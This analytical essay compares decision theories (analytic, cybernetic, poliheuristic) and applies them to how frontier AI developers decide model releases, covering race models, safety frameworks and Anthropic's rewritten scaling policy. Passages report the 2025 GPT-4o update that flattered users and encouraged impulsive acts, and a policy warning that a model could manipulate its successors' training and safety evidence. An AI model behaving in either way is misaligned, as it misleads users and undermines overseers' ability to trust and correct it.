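Marra's budget figures cover 34 years of real decisions, with wars, elections and billions of dollars at stake, whereas volunteers in an experiment may have to pretend to be the president. But the same sequence of budgets could come from an office following a rule, a planner avoiding sudden changes or a group convinced that the Soviets were about to attack. Experiments can separate these possibilities much better, although they replace the organisation with an individual or a handful of strangers.

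Researchers could get some of both advantages from a change in what a ministry reports. Suppose a ministry raises its minimum acceptable pass rate from 19 in 20 to 39 in 40, for reasons unrelated to any weapon's quality. One weapon's rate stays at 19 in 20, and its engineers have learned nothing new about it. An analytic ministry has no new reason to hold deliveries, apart from any penalty for missing the target, but a cybernetic one will hold them because the rate it monitors is now below the minimum.

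## Combining the three approaches

The Air Force officers who mixed search strategies within one problem don't fit neatly into a single approach, and a whole government is even less likely to. In the invented ministry, the safety office could follow a routine, the minister could rely on a belief about the rival, and the cabinet could compare whatever alternatives reached it. To explain such a decision, a scholar has to say where each approach applies, not just that all three are partly right. There are four main ways to do that.

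| The approach depends on | What the combination predicts |
|---|---|
| The stage of the decision | The same officials work differently when they define a problem and when they choose an answer |
| The type of decision-maker | An official decides in the same way on different problems, and a successor may decide differently |
| The circumstances | The same official changes approach when, for example, time runs short or the problem is unfamiliar |
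| The level | Individuals, offices and the government as a whole work in different ways at the same time |

### Stages of one decision

Crawford divides a decision into formulation and solution. In formulation, officials identify the problem and search for alternatives. In solution, they take in new information, evaluate the alternatives and choose. A routine or a belief might therefore determine which alternatives reach the minister, who then compares their outcomes.

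If so, evidence about an alternative will matter a great deal when that alternative is on the minister's list, but hardly at all otherwise. If nobody had proposed the restricted deployment to her, news that it is safer than expected would change nothing. An analytic government would instead put the alternative back on the list once it looked good enough.

Stages may not happen in order, because officials may go back and redefine the problem when they get new information. Historians should therefore decide where one stage ends before they look for a change of approach. Otherwise, they can place the boundary wherever the approach seems to change.

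In *Rational decision-making* (1980), Janice Stein and Raymond Tanter studied Israel's security choices in 1967. Crawford valued their discussion of how analytic, cognitive and cybernetic processes may vary from one stage to the next. The crisis suits this question because Israeli leaders had to decide repeatedly within a few weeks. On 22 May Egypt announced that it was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had said ten years earlier that it would treat such interference as grounds for self-defence. Even so, its cabinet decided on 28 May to wait, and chose war only on 4 June.

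A response prepared in advance could explain why the closure alarmed Israel's leaders so much, but not why they waited almost two weeks. They may have first defined the problem by their old commitment, then chosen the date by comparing waiting with attacking. To support this explanation, a historian would need evidence that ministers made that comparison rather than simply becoming convinced that war was inevitable. Even then, one crisis could not show that other governments change approach at the same stage.

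### People and circumstances

Crawford himself combines the approaches according to the type of decision-maker. For each scale in his operational code, he marked the range he would expect from an analytic, a cognitive and a cybernetic decision-maker, and compared these profiles with those of real officials. He used this comparison to classify Acheson as analytic, Dulles as cognitive and Byrnes as cybernetic. All three held the same office between 1945 and 1959, so differences of job or period are unlikely to explain the contrast.

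But Crawford picked men he expected to fit, so his results can't show how many officials belong to each type. Someone who matched the three types to the three men at random would get all of them right one time in six. Crawford also had to take Byrnes's profile from a psychological biography, because nobody had formally studied Byrnes's operational code. He then reviewed Byrnes's record in office and concluded that only the cybernetic model satisfactorily explained its prominent features. A stronger test would choose officials at random and have one group of researchers predict the officials' decisions from their beliefs before another group read the record.

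There is some evidence that circumstances matter too. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl that tested several models of how presidents deal with their subordinates. It found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the president and his top aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preferences about it. Attention is a useful condition because researchers can measure it separately from the decision, for instance by counting the president's meetings on the subject.

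The effect of high stakes is harder to predict. Russett (1995), in *Processes of Dyadic Choice for War and Peace*, suggested checking whether one rational-choice model fitted minor conflicts better than decisions about war, which are presumably more stressful. Allison, by contrast, expected the rational model to be strongest in the Cuban missile crisis. Both expectations are reasonable, since high stakes give leaders a reason to compare outcomes carefully but may also make it harder to think clearly. To be useful, a theory in which the approach depends on the stakes must specify which approach high stakes favour.

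### From one official to a government

Maoz's *National Choices and International Processes* (1990) brings the conflicting approaches to foreign policy decisions into one framework. It builds up from decisions inside a state to their outcomes, the interactions between states and how these develop over time. It therefore combines the approaches largely by level.

In the book's preface, Maoz recalled calling for such a framework as a graduate student, after finding many conflicting models and inconclusive results. He later decided that integrating the models would be a significant contribution but would not solve the field's main problems, because decision theories do not adequately connect people's choices with long-range international processes. For example, even if we could fully explain why the invented ministry deployed, we could not predict from that explanation whether its rival would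 deploy next.

Maoz also combined personality types with types of government. Russett reports Maoz's claim that people with rigid, authoritarian and cognitively simple personalities who work in centralised or hierarchical regimes are more likely to think strategically. This is surprising, because one might expect rigid thinkers to fit the cognitive approach best. It is also a good claim for a combined theory to make, because researchers could test it and find it false.

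Combining by level is difficult because a government may decide quite differently from the people in it. Bendor and Hammond give the example of the Polaris missile programme, in which the US Navy had several teams work independently on the same key component. If each of four teams has a 40 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one will is:

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87 percent

So an organisation can be much more reliable than its parts. It can also behave in a more complicated way than its rules would suggest. Bendor and Hammond illustrate this with a rule that calculates each decision from the last one:

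next *x* = 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.4, this gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the values never settle down. An office that set its budget this way would look erratic even though it followed a fixed routine. A historian who saw only the budgets might wrongly conclude that officials were changing their minds.

A combination by level also has to specify what passes from one level to the next. However analytic the minister is, she can't weigh the size of a shortfall if the safety office tells her only whether the pass rate is acceptable, but she can if it sends her the full results.

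### Poliheuristic theory

The two-stage theory that Mintz tested on the officers is called poliheuristic, from "poly" (many) and "heuristic" (a mental shortcut). *Mathematical Models of Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (1994) presented it as an alternative to the rational and cybernetic models, but it combines a shortcut with a calculation.

In this theory, a leader first uses a noncompensatory rule to reject any alternative that fails on the critical dimension, however well it does on the others. That dimension is politics, above all the leader's own political survival. The leader then compares the remaining alternatives by overall value or by how well they do on the most important dimension. Redd and Mintz explain the priority of politics by loss aversion. Leaders care more about avoiding failure than about achieving success, so they reject anything that might hurt them politically.

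Suppose the invented government scores three alternatives from 0 to 10, with a higher score for cost meaning a cheaper alternative.

| Alternative | Military value | Cost | Politics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 7 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Full deployment | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Limited deployment | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

If all three scores count equally, an analytic government will delay. If the government requires a score of at least 3 for politics, it will reject delay in the first stage, and full deployment will then beat limited deployment by 15 to 14. If it instead used cost alone to choose between those two in the second stage, it would prefer limited deployment.

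An analytic government could also choose full deployment if it gave politics enough weight. If politics counts one and a half times as much as the other scores, full deployment gets 17, delay 16.5 and limited deployment 16. An observer therefore can't tell from the choice alone whether the government applied a political minimum or gave politics a lot of weight.

If new information raised the military value of delay from 7 to 9, delay's weighted total would rise to 18.5 and the analytic government would switch to it. A government that requires a minimum political score would still reject delay.

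Redd and Mintz review many applications of the theory, including some to nuclear weapons. Sathasivam studied Pakistan's decision to test a nuclear device after India's 1998 tests, and argued that the prime minister could not realistically have done nothing and stayed in government. Mintz found that President George H. W. Bush did not consider withdrawal before the 1991 Gulf War and never compared all the alternatives comprehensively. Saddam Hussein reportedly ruled out leaving Kuwait because he would not risk his political survival.

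These cases fit the theory well, but "politically impossible" can mean several things. The leader may have rejected any option that fell below a fixed political minimum, or may have calculated that losing office would outweigh every benefit. Or, to avoid a painful trade-off, the leader may have inferred that the option was impossible. To tell these apart, a historian would need to know whether anyone estimated the political damage and whether a large enough benefit elsewhere could have made the leader accept it.

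According to Redd and Mintz, Brulé reviewed the research in 2008 and judged poliheuristic theory superior to other decision models. This conclusion deserves some caution because much of the supporting evidence comes from case histories, and because Mintz originated the theory that his article with Redd describes favourably.

Redd and Mintz also contrast poliheuristic theory with the cybernetic approach, which they say lets strengths offset weaknesses in the first stage. That isn't true of the cybernetic ministry, where each signal has its own acceptable range, so an early delivery date can't make up for a bad pass rate. Poliheuristic theory adds the special place of politics and the later comparison of the remaining options.

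### The case against combining

A combined theory has more parts that an analyst can adjust. In the example above, lowering the political minimum to 1 keeps delay among the acceptable options, and it is then chosen. Keeping that minimum at 3 and adding a minimum of 4 for cost also rules out full deployment, leaving only limited deployment. An analyst who sets the minimums after the decision can therefore explain whichever of the three options was chosen.

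Combining the approaches by stage offers even more freedom. If a decision has five steps (diagnosis, search, revision, evaluation and choice) and any of the three approaches may apply at each, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible combinations, so a scholar who tries enough of them will probably find one that fits the case.

A theory's flexibility should count against it when a stricter theory also fits. Suppose the analytic approach gives a 90 percent chance that the ministry will delay, while a loose combination of the approaches gives delay and each of the two other alternatives a one in three chance. If the ministry delays, that result was 2.7 times as likely under the analytic approach, so it is evidence for that approach over the combination.

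Analysts can also unintentionally choose the model after the fact. In Applied Decision Analysis, a method Redd and Mintz describe, the analyst lists a leader's alternatives and the dimensions for judging them, assigns weights and ratings, and then infers which decision rule the leader used. An analyst who already knows what the leader chose may rate the rejected alternatives more harshly. Ratings from people who don't know the leader's choice would be safer.

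Another problem is that different theories often predict the same decision. Redd and Mintz describe three explanations of President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. McDermott argued that Carter accepted a risky mission because he was already losing politically. Brulé argued that Carter first ruled out options that threatened his re-election, then chose among the rest mainly on military and strategic grounds. Smith emphasised that the advisers who favoured the mission outnumbered and outmanoeuvred those who opposed it.

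All three explanations may be partly true, but adding them together does not show how much each one matters. Comparing what they predict under other conditions would help. McDermott's explanation predicts that Carter would have been more cautious if he had been popular and secure. Smith's predicts that the mission would have been less likely if Carter's advisers had been evenly divided. A theory that combines all of these influences must also predict what happens when they conflict.

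Bendor and Hammond made similar complaints about Allison's models. They classified models of policymaking by the number of decision-makers, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's organisational and bargaining models could both belong to the class in which many imperfectly rational people pursue conflicting goals. Allison and Morton Halperin later merged the two models. Bendor and Hammond thought this was probably a mistake, because combining theories before defining them can easily produce inconsistent claims.

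Bendor and Hammond also found that many of Allison's predictions did not follow from his models. He predicted, for example, that an ad hoc group around the president would make the main decisions in a nuclear crisis. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the idea that officials bargain, so confirming it would hardly support the bargaining model. They also argued that the model included too many variables, such as officials' personalities, to explain anything. It was difficult to use even for the missile crisis.

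Allison's rational model, by contrast, left out uncertainty, effects over time and the rival's likely reaction, all of which a rational government would consider. A weak analytic model can make combining the approaches seem necessary when a better analytic model would have been enough.

Nor can combining the approaches explain where new alternatives come from, since none of the three does so on its own.

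### Excusing leaders

Explanations that involve several levels can also make it unclear who is responsible. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) disputed the idea that American presidents are at the mercy of their departments. Bendor and Hammond quote Krasner's argument that the president picks the heads of the large bureaucracies, who must share his values. Krasner adds that the president can make officials give him alternatives when he devotes time to an issue, and that even when he pays no attention, officials know that going against his wishes may anger him.

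If Krasner is right, blaming the bureaucracy can excuse leaders for choices they made or could have prevented. Bendor and Hammond saw no evidence that Kennedy had wanted something other than the blockade in the missile crisis, so there was little reason to call it an unintended result of bargaining. The invented ministry may deploy because no routine requires anyone to act on the stress test, but that is a poor excuse if the minister knew about the gap and left it there.

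But leaders don't control everything. McNamara ordered a joint aircraft but had much less influence over its detailed requirements. Bendor and Hammond accept that subordinates may have allies in Congress or know things the president does not, but doubt that this usually forces him to bargain. To judge a leader fairly, we need to know what the leader knew, who wrote the routine and who could have changed it. Carefully combining the approaches by level can help, because it separates the leader's choices from those of the offices.

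### Making a combination testable

Defenders of combining the approaches can fairly reply that using a single approach is not automatically more rigorous. An analyst can choose utilities, feedback variables or beliefs after the fact as easily as a political minimum. And if officials do change how they decide, a theory in which they always decide the same way will be wrong, however simple it is. Poliheuristic theory is stricter than the claim that everything matters, because it specifies which dimension officials consider first and what they do next.

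A combination is testable only if its supporters say in advance which process applies when. They might propose that the minister compares outcomes if a report concerns a new type of weapon and reaches her at least a month before deployment, and that the ministry otherwise follows its routines. With the original figures, a failed stress test should lead to delay if it reaches her in time, but not if it arrives a week before deployment. The theory would be less credible if she regularly accepted early warnings as accurate and deployed anyway, or stopped deployments because of late reports that no routine required her to act on.

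Researchers also need to measure the conditions separately from the decision. They could estimate a leader's political minimum from private notes or party polling from before the decision, but not from the leader's rejection of an unpopular alternative. Poliheuristic theory would then fail if leaders often chose alternatives below the minimum when acceptable ones were available. It would also fail if minutes showed them accepting serious political damage in return for a large military gain.

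Routine records can help to distinguish the approaches too. Suppose an office has two ways to repair a fault, one that works 80 percent of the time and another that works 60 percent of the time. An analytic office that knew these rates would always use the better one. Bendor and Hammond describe an office that instead becomes more likely to repeat whatever has just worked and less likely to repeat whatever has just failed. If it learns equally from success and failure, its long-run use of the better repair will be:

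(1 − 0.6) ÷ [(1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.6)] = two-thirds

If a combined model is right that the repair office relies on feedback and the minister on calculation, the office's records should show mixed repairs and the minister's should show consistent comparisons.

The combination must also predict new decisions better than any single approach. Researchers could list 40 decisions, use half to set the rules, and use the other half to test them. If the combination predicts 16 of the 20 test decisions correctly and the best single approach predicts 15, the improvement hardly justifies the added complexity. A score of 19 against 12 would be much more convincing, provided that the list included ordinary decisions as well as famous ones.

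## Formal models and written rules for releasing frontier AI

Private companies now make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) that resemble the invented ministry's. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. For each new model, it makes a release decision about whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make the model available. A mistake could cause very great harm, for example if the model helped someone make a biological weapon.

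### The options

| Option | Who can use the model | Whether the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes, though the model may already have influenced the next one |
| Selected customers | Organisations the developer has vetted | Largely, by ending their access |
| General access | Anyone who accepts the terms, through the developer's servers | Largely, but not any harm already done |
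| Open weights | Anyone, on their own computers | No, because copies remain in circulation |
| Delay | Nobody new for the time being | Yes, though a rival may release first |
| Cancellation | Nobody | Yes, if the developer keeps the model |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

Internal use is also a choice with its own dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that a model used heavily inside an AI developer could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. Developers can also combine options, for instance by giving trusted customers a version with fewer restrictions than the public one.

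### How a developer differs from a ministry

Developers can decide much faster than governments. Governments discussed the Multilateral Force for four years. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a conclusion it had reached the night before about an unreleased model, based on tests run over the previous few days.

The group that decides is also smaller than a cabinet. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer normally make the final judgement on whether a model's risks are acceptable. Such a group has fewer departments to satisfy, so it probably bargains less, and the beliefs of one or two people may matter more.

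Developers may lose customers and investors to a rival with a better model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that a company's returns favour speed and market share, while society's returns depend on its ability to absorb shocks. A ministry also has rivals, but it can ask its government to regulate domestic companies or negotiate a treaty, while a developer can only argue for such measures.

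Governments also impose risks on outsiders, as the United States did when it flew hydrogen bombs over Greenland. But a government must at least answer to its own citizens, while most of the people a released model could harm have no vote in the company that releases it.

### What the developer counts

On the analytic approach, a developer releases a model when it expects the benefit to exceed the harm. Let *B* be the developer's benefit from releasing now instead of waiting, *p* the chance that release causes a disaster, *L* the total loss from the disaster, and *s* the share of that loss the developer counts. It releases if:

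*B* > *p* × *s* × *L*

Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit of $2 billion but carry a 0.5 percent chance of a disaster costing $1,000 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a developer that counted all of it would wait. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that. If it considers only its own losses, the expected loss is $0.5 billion, so it releases the model. It would tolerate a risk of up to 2 percent, ten times the 0.2 percent it would accept if it counted all the harm.

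Outsiders may also benefit. If customers gain $4 billion more from the model than they pay for it, the total benefit is $6 billion and release is better for society. So showing that a developer ignored harm to others doesn't prove that release was bad for society, because the developer may also have ignored benefits to them.

Competition can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise hold back, even if it counts all the harm. Suppose a rival is 80 percent likely to release an equally dangerous model, and a criminal needs only one of them. Releasing then raises the chance of disaster from 0.4 to 0.5 percent, which adds only $1 billion of expected harm, so the developer releases its model. The rival can reason the same way, so both may release even though each would have waited if it were alone. This argument depends on the two models being substitutes. If each could independently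 escape its developer's control, a second release would add almost the full 0.5 percent.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

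A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose none of *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

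*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
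| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skip precautions. If capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, so it takes few when that lead is narrow. In this model, ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public information. But public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low, as in the last row.

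This result is a poor argument for secrecy between real developers. A company that has tested its own model can't go back to knowing nothing about it. The teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot watch each other and respond. Armstrong and colleagues themselves noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### Models in which rivals can wait

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examined when two rival states would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If enmity is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the lagging state is nearly as capable as the leader, it cuts corners on safety to gain an advantage. In this second case, the shared risk falls if the lagging state catches up, so a closer race can be safer.

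They also found that making a technology safer may not make the world safer. Suppose two developers could each release a powerful model with a 20 percent chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5 percent chance, and both choose the weaker one. If research halves the powerful model's risk to 10 percent, competition may lead them to switch to it, which would double the risk from each release from 5 to 10 percent.

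*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revisits the question of what rivals know about each other's capabilities. Its model suggests that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

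Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite because the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how much to gamble. Firms that can respond to what they see can use it to punish a rival that races.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also helps clarify the warning about safety research. Faster safety progress favours pacing, while a lower chance of disaster when the technology is a given distance ahead of safety favours racing. Whether safety research encourages restraint may therefore depend on which of these it changes.

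*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a similar game. Its analysis compares players who are always safe with players who are always unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 points each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earns about 122 unless a disaster wipes out the score. Against a safe player, being unsafe therefore gives a higher expected score than being safe unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 52 percent. Between 52 and 92 percent, it is stable for both players to be safe and also for both to be unsafe.

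Falling behind led players to take more risks. They may have treated the leader's position as a reference point, as prospect theory would suggest, but a player who calculates the odds might also gamble when caution can no longer win.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies game theory to two states choosing whether to race or pause. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and technological uncertainty.

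### How much faster competition makes developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how competition affects the speed and risk of AI's progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three racing developers take 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months. The estimated chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and about 4 percent under the rule.

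Gan attributes most of the developers' haste to competition for commercial leadership. Each developer also bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, but this explains little of the haste. Gan assumes that developers discount the future by 0.25 percent a month. A developer that counted only a third of the danger would therefore accept another month's delay if it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.75 percentage points. At racing speed, a month's delay reduces the hazard by 8.3 points, so even this developer ought to slow down.

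Part of this conclusion is built into the model. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into making models more capable, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 75 percent figure is also a judgement, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent, the contest explains 44 percent of the difference between racing and coordination instead of 65 percent, averaged over two ways of calculating it.

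In the model, if every developer immediately published its findings on how to make AI systems more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that developers actually publish late and leave much out. The model treats catastrophe as a loss of control, so it does not measure the danger that someone will download an AI system's weights and misuse it.

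In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Audits could still reduce the danger by making developers more careful. But in the model, requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent.

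All these formal models assume that players compare outcomes, so they cannot show that real developers do. For example, a company might release an AI model at the time the equations predict only because it always releases in the spring.

### Safety frameworks as feedback systems

A safety framework is a developer's published rules linking a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards. It resembles the cybernetic procedure, since staff test a model, compare the result with a capability threshold and apply a prepared response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's framework all have this structure.

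| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signals | Biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities | Help with chemical or biological weapons, capacity for sabotage, automation of research | Early-warning tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Four described capabilities | Critical Capability Levels |
| Response | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risks | Stronger safety requirements |
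| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Designated internal bodies |

OpenAI's leaders can reject their advisers' recommendation, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Outside reviewers can publish criticisms but cannot stop a release.

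OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The rule is noncompensatory, so a severe danger that nobody can measure is excluded. OpenAI also removed persuasion because it did not fit the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing. He accepted that society would have to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thought that this did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

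Other dangers fall between the categories. Mengesha's examples are a cyberattack that disables biological safety systems in laboratories, and psychological harm that builds up among vulnerable users. He proposes a public register in which developers, governments and others would file their planned responses to such scenarios. This would produce more prepared responses, but somebody would still have to imagine the scenarios.

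Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold takes judgement as well as test results. OpenAI combined tests with expert opinion before concluding in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. In its log of policy revisions, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

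Anthropic has since revised that threshold twice. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to be doubling the overall rate of progress. If progress would normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition does not apply if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it by the same amount. The company reasoned that the steady trend might well continue. But the monitored rate could then stay in range while dependence on AI grew, and it could jump if those factors disappeared.

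### Anthropic drops its pledge

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, defined safety levels with required protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This commitment was fixed in advance and did not depend on what rivals did.

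Anthropic had already loosened some of its other rules. After completing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A cybernetic office might well respond to a missed deadline this way, but Anthropic also gave an analytic reason, which was that frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened.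 It also considered fixed lists of protections too rigid for future models, and preferred to ask whether a developer could make a strong argument that its model was safe.

Anthropic kept two conditional commitments to delay, both for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make such a case, it will delay as needed to match their precautions.

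Gan's model partly supports the company's reasoning, since rivals slow only part of the way when one developer slows down. But even that reduces risk somewhat. And if the danger is in Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate range, developers may race mainly because each expects the others to. A public pledge might help change that expectation, and withdrawing the pledge might confirm it.

Mengesha criticised an earlier Anthropic provision that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. He called it a relaxation of commitments and saw no safety benefit in it. The same objection applies more strongly to the rewritten policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's framework clearer than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because it does not specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI may also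 adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

Another weakness is that neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues would expect the leader to take the fewest precautions. The decision to delay also depends heavily on what the company's leaders believe about their competitors. If they are convinced that a rival is only weeks behind, they can regard delay as pointless, much as the invented minister did. Anthropic must publish an analysis of the competition when it affects the decision, which gives outsiders some chance to check that belief.

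Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April 2026 it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and later that month it gave the trust power to request outside reviews. The May version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, changed the research threshold and required the company to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. None of these versions restored the unconditional pledge.

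### Signs to look for in a release decision

The rewritten policy relies more on comparing risks with benefits and less on set responses. It requires a written case that a model's benefits justify its risks, but this does not show that Anthropic's leaders now decide analytically. As with McNamara's memoranda, the written case may only defend a decision already made. Dated drafts, staff objections and risk estimates from before and after each test would be better evidence of how they decide.

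No published study appears to have applied the three approaches to AI developers. The table below is an original application, based on the evidence that distinguishes the approaches in government decisions. Nobody has yet tested it on a set of releases.

| What to examine | Analytic approach | Cybernetic approach | Cognitive approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Leaders compare the likely results of delay, limited access and general release | Staff prepare the scheduled release and check only whether the model has passed | Leaders dismiss every option but one as impossible |
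| Trade-offs | Someone records how much extra risk an earlier release is worth | Safety and product teams each meet their own targets | Leaders maintain that the fastest course is also the safest |
| Test results | Risk estimates change even when no threshold is crossed | Nothing changes until a result crosses a threshold | Leaders look for faults only in unwelcome results |
| Dangers outside the tests | A credible report can delay release | A well-known danger has no effect because no rule covers it | Leaders reinterpret the danger to fit what they already believe |
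| News about rivals | Leaders revise their estimate of what delay would cost | A rival's release triggers a prepared response | Leaders treat both speed and restraint by rivals as proof of a race |
| Evidence against the approach | Estimates stay the same after relevant and reliable news | Leaders stop a release because of a report that no rule required them to consider | Leaders readily give up a central belief when evidence contradicts it |

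## Release decisions by AI developers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly explained four release decisions in enough detail for an outsider to look for the signs of each approach.

| Decision | What the developer knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, OpenAI, April 2025 | Its measurements looked good, but some testers had doubts | Released the update and withdrew it within days |
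| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic, May 2025 | It could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | Released the model under stricter safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI, September 2026 | The model had Critical cyber capabilities | Released it in stages and restricted its most advanced cyber features |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, September 2026 | The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | Cancelled the release |

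### The GPT-4o update

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people a week used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic in that it flattered people, fed their anger, confirmed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. Staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

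In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It trains a model partly by scoring its answers, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This and several other changes had each looked like an improvement when staff tested them separately, but together they seem to have weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

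Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those on behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured it, and the testers did not name it as the problem.

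OpenAI could have launched the update, held it back or tested it for longer. By its own account, it considered whether to hold the update back solely because of testers' impressions, despite good results. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

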